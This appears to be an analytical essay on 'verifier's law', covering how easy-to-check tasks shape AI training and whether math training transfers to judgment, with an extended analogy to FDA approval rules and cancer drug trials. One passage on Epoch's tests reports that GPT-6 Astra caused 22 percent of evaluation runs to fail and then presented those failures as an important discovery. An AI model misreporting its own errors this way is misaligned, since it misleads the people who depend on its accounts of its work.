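In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turns this into a general rule. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify, which the sorting routine and the lawsuit meet to very different degrees.

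| Wei's condition | Sorting routine | Advice on settling a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Competent lawyers disagree |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | A trial takes years, and a settlement cancels it |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only as many as there are lawyers to grade |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, if the specification is complete | Luck decides many cases |
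| The check can rank solutions | Yes, by the share of tests they pass | Roughly, by lawyers' preferences |

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gave a shorter list in November 2025. The model must be able to start again (resettable), make many attempts (efficient) and get an automatic score for each one (rewardable). Wei's list doesn't include resetting. The lawsuit can't be reset, because the client can settle only once.

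People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a programming problem. Once these exist, anyone can check a new solution quickly.

Verifier's law is a useful rule of thumb, not a physical law. Nobody has a scale for verifiability, so "proportional" in Wei's statement of it can't be taken literally. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of them easy to check. But Wei also points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check, which is the other half of the claim.

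Several cases fit Wei's rule poorly. Language models could write fluent essays before RLVR because they learned from human writing, even though checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. A famous open problem may have a proof that a computer could check in minutes, yet a model can learn nothing from the problem as long as every attempt fails. Wei's rule allows for this by covering only solvable tasks, but that makes it hard to refute, because one can always say that an unsolved task was not yet solvable.

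Toner adds that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Whether a chemical synthesis will work is a question of fact, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out. A program can easily check many of the constraints a poem might have to satisfy, even though there is no single right poem, but it can't check whether the poem is good.

A model can also lead in one field and trail in another, even when computers can check both equally well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. On the software index it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both companies can use proof checkers and test suites, so the difference probably comes from their data, budgets or priorities.

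### What laboratories buy

AI labs build some of their training tasks and buy others from specialized companies. They typically buy an environment, such as a working copy of Excel, and a set of tasks to go with it. One task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region, with a grader that compares the result with a reference solution.

Barber and Denain report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. They cite an estimate by Mechanize that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing time, so a badly made task can waste more money on computing than the task itself cost. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is small next to the roughly $19 billion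 that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

Mathematics and code came first, but they no longer account for all of the growth. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that "math might be shrinking", and another said that math tasks are easy to create but improve other skills less. This fits poorly with verifier's law, because mathematics is still about as easy to check as any subject can be. Demand was growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. In October 2026, a company of nine people was selling finance environments to four leading American laboratories, at an annual rate in the tens of millions of dollars (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Two months later, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) described a company that licenses corporate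 data and builds simulated offices. Both companies supplied their own revenue figures.

One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work meets both criteria. Their interest in office work is therefore not a move into judgment. They have less reason to buy a task that involves deciding whether the trip behind an expense report was worth taking.

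Even for code, passing the checks is an imperfect measure of quality. A researcher told Barber and Denain that several programs may pass the same tests although one has a much better design. The tests can also be wrong. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the training-data business, OpenAI stopped using the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after a review of 138 tasks found substantial flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Code therefore satisfies Wei's fourth condition less well than proofs do.

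### Proofs, charts and employee surveys

By late 2026, AI was very strong in mathematics. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that complexity theorists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a polynomial in the size of the table, and the new proofs establish that the permanent needs more than any polynomial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, which certify them well beyond what a journal normally demands. Three days earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*,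 had described how Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether anyone can follow it. OpenAI published 372 mathematical results in October, some with Lean certificates. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward one of these theorems and found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from an AI. This is one expert's reaction to one paper, but it is what we would expect if training rewarded correctness but not clarity.

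The models did less well at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded them by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmarks.

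In an earlier round of the same test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style, though it had become so reliable at simpler charts that Epoch had removed that task from the test and partly automated it.

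In a study by Perceptyx, a company that sells employee surveys, seven models passed 76 to 82 percent of the tasks with clear, verifiable answers, HR Dive reported in July 2026. On tasks that required interpreting employees' open-ended comments, the pass rate fell as low as 33 percent. Perceptyx has an interest in the finding that interpretation is difficult, but its result resembles Epoch's.

These figures probably exaggerate a real contrast with mathematics. A list of 372 solved problems leaves out the models' failures, while Epoch's averages include them. Some of the advantage in mathematics may also come from filtering after training rather than from greater skill. A laboratory can generate thousands of attempted proofs and publish the one that passes an automatic check, but no program can pick the clearest of a thousand charts. Epoch's tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to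 grading, since they require models to gather context and use several tools.

### Diagnosis with an answer key

Medicine looks like an exception, since diagnosis is a standard example of expert judgment. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

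The difficult cases all had known answers because the journal had published a final diagnosis for each. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. A language model compared each proposed diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5 under rules that physicians had written. A score of 4 or more counted as correct. When physicians regraded 112 of the answers, they disagreed with the model on only five. Doctors had already done the hard part of the verification when they treated these patients and wrote up their cases.

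Microsoft could measure diagnostic skill because the cases had known answers, but that doesn't explain where the skill came from. In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO made an existing model act as a panel of five doctors. OpenAI's o3, a general model, scored 78.6 percent without the panel, which mainly reduced the cost of the medical tests. So o3 was already very good at diagnosis before Microsoft did anything. OpenAI may have trained it on other medical problems with known answers, or the skill may have come from medical texts or carried over from other training. Microsoft's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

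The benchmark also leaves out much of what doctors do. It has no answer key for whether a frail patient should undergo a risky operation, and it didn't measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar point about three benchmarks of professional work outside coding. Their tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean AI could take over the whole job.

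### The extra push from a gate

If training already favors formal fields, a gate is responsible only for what it adds. Suppose that in the invented laboratory, easy checking doubles the payoff from formal research, so that both fields have a weight of 2. The laboratory then spends 50 percent of its budget on the formal field before any gate exists, instead of 20 percent. The same gate as before raises this to 91 percent. The gate has caused a rise of 41 percentage points, but someone who didn't know about the training advantage might credit it with the whole rise of 71 points from 20 percent.

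With a fourfold advantage, the formal share of spending would start at 80 percent and the gate would raise it to 98 percent. The gate multiplies the ratio of formal to judgment-heavy spending by about 10.7 in every version, but the share has less room to rise if the laboratory already favors formal work. A strict gate could therefore have a small visible effect in an industry that already trains mostly on tasks it can check.

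AI laboratories don't publish their training budgets by field, so outsiders don't know how they currently divide this spending. The available estimates mix categories. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, but gives no separate figure for training environments.

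Laboratories' spending priorities are also already changing. If a gate had taken effect in early 2026, an economist comparing budgets before and after might have seen money move from mathematics into office work, a shift laboratories were making anyway, and concluded that the gate had failed. A better test would compare two equally profitable fields that are equally easy to check, only one of which needs certification. Even then, laboratories would probably start to adjust as soon as they expected the rule, months or years before it took effect.

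## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to judgment

If a gate shifts a laboratory's research toward mathematics, the effect on its progress at legal advice depends on how much of the mathematical skill carries over. Suppose that progress equals √x_J + τ√x_F, where x_J is spending on judgment-heavy research, x_F is spending on formal research, and τ measures how much skill transfers. Before the gate, the hypothetical laboratory spent 80 on judgment-heavy research and 20 on formal research. Under the gate, it spends about 27 and 73. If τ is 0, progress at legal advice falls by 42 percent, from 8.9 to 5.2. If τ is 0.5, it falls by 15 percent, and if τ is 1, it rises slightly, from 13.4 to 13.7.

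### Math problems, chat requests and two kinds of reward

Many comparisons of training methods change the prompts and the reward at the same time. The model trained on mathematics gets its rewards from a verifier, while the one trained on conversation gets them from a reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately.

Yin and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Every training run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. They then tested each model on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). In the two conversation tests, another AI model judges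 each answer against one from a version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
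| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Scores in mathematics and code hardly depend on the type of training. Chat training did about as well on MATH500 as math training, although only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Conversation scores depend on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with math prompts and 12.7 with questions from many subjects. Training on more checkable questions didn't help much. General-Reasoner, an existing model trained on 230,000 of them, scored 30.3.

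Even so, math training with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain from training that included no conversation. Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, about a quarter of the model's Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit, and after math training only 3 percent did. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to act as an assistant. Math training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

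The results for an 8-billion-parameter base model were similar to those for the smaller one. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 14.2 to 35.6 with math training and to 63.6 with chat training. Its MATH500 scores were again close, at 82.4 and 81.0.

These models are small by the standards of 2026, and they gave single answers without extended reasoning. The experiments included no long tasks. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash regraded the 4-billion-parameter models, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for math training and 21.9 for chat training. Chat training still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

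### Why chat training helped with mathematics

Training with a verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't teach a model to explain itself or work out what a user needs. A reward model scores the whole response, and Yin and colleagues suggest that a good one may also have learned something about correctness. The prompts matter too, because good answers to a request for travel advice can vary much more than good answers to a competition problem.

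The base model had also learned a lot of mathematics before this training. Chat training on only 1,000 prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4, more than half of the eventual gain, while its AlpacaEval score kept climbing as the number of prompts rose from 1,000 to 5,000. A little reinforcement learning of almost any kind seems to bring out mathematical skill that the model already has. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with the same base model. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised its MATH500 score by 18 to 24 points, compared with 26 for training on mathematics.

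However, reasoning may have improved less than those gains suggest. The model scored about 40 percent at the start of Yang and colleagues' training runs, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 percent for the same model on the same test before any training. Much of the gap must come from how each team ran the test, and a model can close such a gap by learning to present its answers in the form the grader expects.

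Chat training is unlikely to replace math training at the frontier. On AIME, a harder competition, Yin and colleagues' math-trained model scored 14.3 percent and their chat-trained model 11.7 percent. DeepSeek raised a much larger model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, using far more training and rewarding only verifiable answers.

Reasoning at length can help a model in conversation if its training rewards good conversation. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to think before answering everyday requests, and had a reward model score the answers. One of their Llama models scored 50.4 on the chat test WildBench, compared with 42.0 for a version that had the same training but answered directly. On tests of chat and creative writing, models that had learned to reason from mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on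 average than Bhaskar and colleagues' models.

### Conflicting results in planning, law and medicine

Other experiments have tested transfer on subjects closer to professional work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains over to other fields. Transfer seemed to depend on the training method. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

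They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once by imitating another model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a planning test from 10.7 to 65.4 and on medical exam questions from 37.6 to 40.2. Its instruction-following score barely changed, at 70.0 compared with 69.2. After imitation, the instruction-following score fell to 42.3, perhaps because copying another model's solutions changes a model more than rewarding its own. Imitation also raised the planning score, to 68.6. Since two such different methods produced similar gains, the original 10.7 probably reflects an easily fixed problem, such as answer format, more than an inability to plan.

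The training method can't be the whole explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on Huan and colleagues' math problems to train the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The Gemma model had already been trained as an assistant, as had the Llama model that gained little from math training.

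Cheng and colleagues explain such results by the strategies a model uses. In their theory, math training makes a model drop some strategies and keep the others in their old proportions. If S is the set of strategies it keeps for a new question, and M is the set that would work, the chance that it picks one that works is

P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the probability before training. In an invented example, a client asks whether to settle a lawsuit. The model calculates the value of a trial 50 percent of the time, asks what the client can afford to lose 30 percent of the time, and compares past cases 20 percent of the time. If math training keeps calculation and comparison, their shares rise to 71 and 29 percent, and the model stops asking. Clients who needed a calculation get better advice. A client whom a loss would bankrupt gets worse advice, because the model never finds out.

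Real training is less drastic. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the average number of distinct strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of its answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though some of these strategies may have been rare before rather than absent.

The evidence conflicts most sharply on law and medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the models their developers started from. Training on mathematics, code or both raised average scores by 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lowered them by 0.3 on tests of legal, financial, medical and other knowledge. Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, and its scores on these knowledge tests fell.

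A later study involving two members of that team suggests the opposite. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) calculate a lower bound that a model's true accuracy very probably exceeds. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the bound on general-knowledge questions, including law and medicine, was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics also helped with programming and database queries. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and after training on database queries, the bound for mathematics was 4.0 points below the original accuracy.

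The math training probably didn't teach the model any law. Zhu and colleagues compressed everything the model had learned from it into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, so the gain must have come mostly from better use of knowledge the model already had. Some of the gain may only reflect formatting, because the grader accepted a general-knowledge answer only if it was in a box, and the model had learned to box its answers in math training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so it probably had fewer such easy gains left.

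Transfer between formal fields is often larger. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic puzzles, and its scores rose by 29.1 points in algebra and 22.3 in geometry. A program grades every task in their collection, so these gains are weak evidence about transfer to giving advice. Transfer can also be small between formal fields. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, math training raised the score on logic puzzles by 9 points, while training on logic raised it by 77.

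### A model with 671 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues found no sign that small models transfer poorly because of their size. Among the open models they compared, larger versions gained more in the fields they had trained on, without a matching improvement in other fields. But their largest model had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, of which about 37 billion are active at a time, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*.

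*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for each stage of DeepSeek's training. R1-Zero, the version trained only with automatic checks, scored 77.9 percent on AIME but 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The finished R1, after further training on general data and human preferences, scored 79.8 and 87.6 on the same tests.

An intermediate stage of R1's training gives a cleaner comparison. After training the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, which raised the AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0. AlpacaEval rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that such training has limited effect on tests of user preference. R1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but its results are strong evidence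 that size alone does not make mathematical training carry over to conversation.

There is less evidence about agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, concludes that transfer in reasoning depends heavily on the field. Huan and colleagues' planning test consists of questions about plans and doesn't require the model to carry one out, so a model could do well on it and still manage a three-week project badly.

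### Values for the transfer parameter

We can roughly estimate τ for conversation from Yin and colleagues' results by dividing the gain from math training with a verifier by the gain from chat training with a reward model. The ratio is the fraction of chat training's benefit that math training provided with the same number of prompts.

| Starting model | Test | Gain from math | Gain from chat | Ratio |
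|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.6 | 56.9 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 4B, base | Arena-Hard | 37.7 | 52.9 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.4 | 49.4 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 8B, base | Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 39.5 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3B, already an assistant | AlpacaEval 2 | 2.5 | 14.3 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B, already an assistant | Arena-Hard | 1.2 | 19.9 | 0.06 |

The hypothetical laboratory's progress at giving advice would fall by 7 percent under the gate if τ were 0.71, and by 38 percent if it were 0.06. The low values are probably more relevant, since a laboratory facing a new gate would already have capable assistants and would have made the easy gains. The Llama figures come from one small model, but results from DeepSeek's intermediate stage support them.

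The parameter can also be negative, as the drop in DeepSeek's Arena-Hard score shows. The order of training seems to matter. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model that trained on science and then on math scored 25 percent in science, down from 38 percent before the math training. It reached 41 percent when math came first. When Yin and colleagues gave their chat-trained model further math training, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. A laboratory that responded to a gate by adding math training to a finished assistant could therefore make the assistant worse.

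A laboratory could avoid most of this by mixing the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a model on half math and half chat prompts, with a reward model for both, and it scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Good conversation is thus fairly easy to preserve, and a laboratory has reason to preserve it even when its customers mostly buy code, because they still have to talk to the model.

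### Preferred answers and good judgment

As defined so far, τ measures whether training on mathematics makes answers more likable. Suppose two AI advisers answer the client who has been offered $200,000 to settle. One writes a warm, well-organized page that puts her chance of winning at 55 percent, and the other puts it at 40 percent in three blunt sentences. If 40 percent is right, the blunt adviser has served her better, but a judge given only the two answers can't determine which estimate is right and may well prefer the longer answer.

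Outcomes would be a better test, but a researcher would need many trials. If clients in such cases really win 40 percent of the time, it would take about 330 trials to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the 40 percent forecast is more accurate.

Judges can also have systematic biases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard AI judges undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent model text, so training on their scores would teach a model to write worse. Yin and colleagues corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, and chat training still scored higher, at 77.0 against 62.8. That correction can't remove a preference for answers that merely sound wise. Some of the measured benefit of chat training may therefore come from learning what judges like, and the true τ for judgment could be higher than the table suggests. For example, training on mathematics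 might make a model more careful with the arithmetic of a settlement offer, an improvement that a judge of conversation could easily overlook.

It could also be lower, because a verifier that rewards only right answers gives no credit for admitting doubt, so the model scores best by always guessing. A client deciding whether to go to trial needs to know how uncertain the adviser is. The legal and medical tests in *Breaking Barriers* are somewhat closer to this kind of work than AlpacaEval is, and they showed no benefit from training on mathematics. But these tests also have answer keys. A more direct experiment would train one model on mathematics and another on legal advice, then compare their forecasts for lawsuits that ended after both models had finished training.

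## What approval rules did to drug research and medical AI

Training experiments can show what legal advice would lose if a laboratory moved its research into mathematics, but not whether a verification gate would cause that move. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. The proof the FDA requires for a new medicine takes much longer to gather for some diseases than for others. If approval rules steer research, companies should favor the diseases where gathering it is faster.

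### Two prostate cancer trials

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013), Budish, Roin and Williams tested this prediction on cancer drugs. The FDA usually accepts a cancer drug as effective only if it helps patients live longer. Researchers compare deaths among patients who take the drug with deaths among those who don't, so they can't finish a trial until enough patients have died.

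By a rough calculation, researchers need to observe about 380 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter. Suppose 1,000 patients join a trial of such a drug on the same day. The 380th death comes after about 1.7 years if 20 percent of patients without the drug survive for five years, but after about 12 years if 80 percent do, even though the drug is equally effective in both cases.

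Those survival rates roughly match two real prostate cancer trials from 2011. In a 3-year trial, researchers tested a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. They followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. In an 18-year trial, researchers tested a treatment for localized cancer, which has not spread, and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for the shorter trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the longer one.

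A long trial also uses up a drug's patent term. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a drug, long before they sell it. If the trial starts right away, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2. US law gives some companies back half a year for each year of trials, up to five years, so the 18-year trial could leave 7 years instead. An AI developer can also lose selling time, even without a patent, if rivals overtake its model while it waits for a decision.

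Budish and colleagues counted the trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011. Some trials appear in more than one row here because they enrolled patients at several stages.

| Purpose of the trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | Few (no exact figure) | More than 17,000 |
| Treat metastatic cancer | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
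| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Treat localized cancer | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

They also compared 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, and found 8.7 percent fewer trials when the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life lost to each cancer, barely changed the result.

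### Blood cancers and public money

These counts don't prove that waiting discourages research. Early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, or patients with early cancers may be less willing to try drugs. To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers. Doctors can tell whether leukemia is in remission by counting blood cells, and the FDA accepts such measurements as a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the final outcome. In a sample of approved cancer drugs, 92 percent of those for blood cancers had relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 percent of the rest.

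Among blood cancers, companies and public funders ran no fewer trials for patients with good prospects than for patients with poor ones. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers. Scientific difficulty and weak demand therefore don't explain the shortage of research on long-lived patients with other cancers, because they should have caused the same shortage in blood cancers.

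When patients die quickly and a surrogate saves little time, Budish and colleagues found about the same number of trials for blood cancers and other cancers. If blood cancers attracted more research only because they were easier to study, they should have had more trials in these cases too. This is fairly convincing evidence that shortening the wait increases research.

Patients benefit from getting treatments sooner, so even a funder that cared only about the public good would prefer short trials, all else equal. Companies' preference for short trials therefore doesn't show that they neglect long projects too much. To test whether they do, Budish and colleagues compared private with public funding. When the five-year survival rate was 10 points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more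 than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all had public funding.

The registry names a sponsor for only about half of the trials. Public funders may also choose long trials because companies avoid them, which would exaggerate the difference in patience between the two. Even then, companies would be leaving long trials for the government to fund.

The history of cancer prevention fits this account. All six drugs or vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, showed that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, so they didn't have to wait to see whether cancer developed.

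The study is strong evidence about the approval lag, but not about a gate's other effects. Drugs for all of these cancers faced the same regulator, so Budish and colleagues compared long waits with short ones, not a gate with no gate. They also didn't measure the effect of pass rates, which caused most of the shift in the invented laboratory. They couldn't determine how much of the companies' behavior came from expiring patents and how much from impatience.

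### The estimate of 890,000 life-years

Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003, especially where patients already had fairly good prospects. Budish and colleagues used this difference to estimate what patients lost through long trials:

1. They calculated how much survival would have improved for other cancers if it had followed the pattern for blood cancers. On average, the five-year survival rate in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher.
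2. They converted this into time. In their data, raising the five-year survival rate from 0 to 100 percent adds 8.1 years of life, so 13.2 points add about 1.07 years per patient.
3. They did this for each type and stage of cancer and multiplied by the number of Americans who learned in 2003 that they had it. The total was about 890,000 life-years.

At $100,000 per life-year, the loss for that one year's patients is $89 billion. The 95 percent confidence interval is $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years.

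Budish and colleagues warn that this number doesn't measure the harm from companies' preference for short projects. Shorter trials would save lives even without that preference, because every successful drug would arrive sooner. The estimate also depends on other cancers having surrogates as good as blood counts, and many had none. In prostate cancer, for example, doctors can measure a protein called PSA in the blood, but nobody knew whether a drug that lowered it would help patients live longer.

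Budish and colleagues also estimate that a one-year change in the wait changes research investment by 7 to 23 percent. This lesser-known estimate is more useful for predicting how AI laboratories would respond to a gate. In the payoff model with square-root returns, it corresponds to a discount rate of roughly 4 to 14 percent, somewhat below the 20 percent in the invented example, though AI developers may well be less patient than drug companies.

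### What surrogate endpoints let through

Surrogate measures such as tumor shrinkage give results sooner, but a drug can shrink tumors without helping patients live longer. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must run a confirmatory trial while it sells the drug.

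Of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). The FDA had nevertheless converted 63 percent of them to regular approval.

The FDA could convert more drugs to regular approval than had shown a benefit because it often accepted another surrogate in the confirmatory trial. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports that 40 percent of the conversions were based on longer survival and 44 percent on progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies.

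*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern over a longer period. It examined all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still waiting. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions showed a significant gain in survival. Withdrawals typically came nearly four years after approval, so patients could take a drug for years before anyone learned that its evidence had not held up.

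Tibau and colleagues also found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the company had already started the confirmatory trial by the time of the accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it had not. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require companies to start these trials before approval. The process also finished sooner for drugs with good results, which suggests that companies hurry when they expect good results.

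Early access helped some patients a great deal. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance program for older adults, used drugs during the early-access period. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, but three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug that lengthened survival for their type of cancer. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained, with a range from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

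A drug that shows no survival gain may still improve patients' quality of life, or its trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs it studied. Most of the researchers work at the drug company Genentech, and patients who get a new drug in ordinary practice may differ from those who don't. The study is therefore weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it is a reason not to treat every unconfirmed drug as a failure.

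Surrogates work much better once research has shown that they predict the final outcome. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials confirmed the link, and drug companies could then win approval for heart drugs by showing that they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting for heart attacks. Budish and colleagues point out that a company would have had little reason to pay for this research, because its competitors could have used the results. A company that wanted a quick test of AI legal advice would have the same problem, because its competitors could also use a study showing that lawyers' grades of the advice predict how clients fare.

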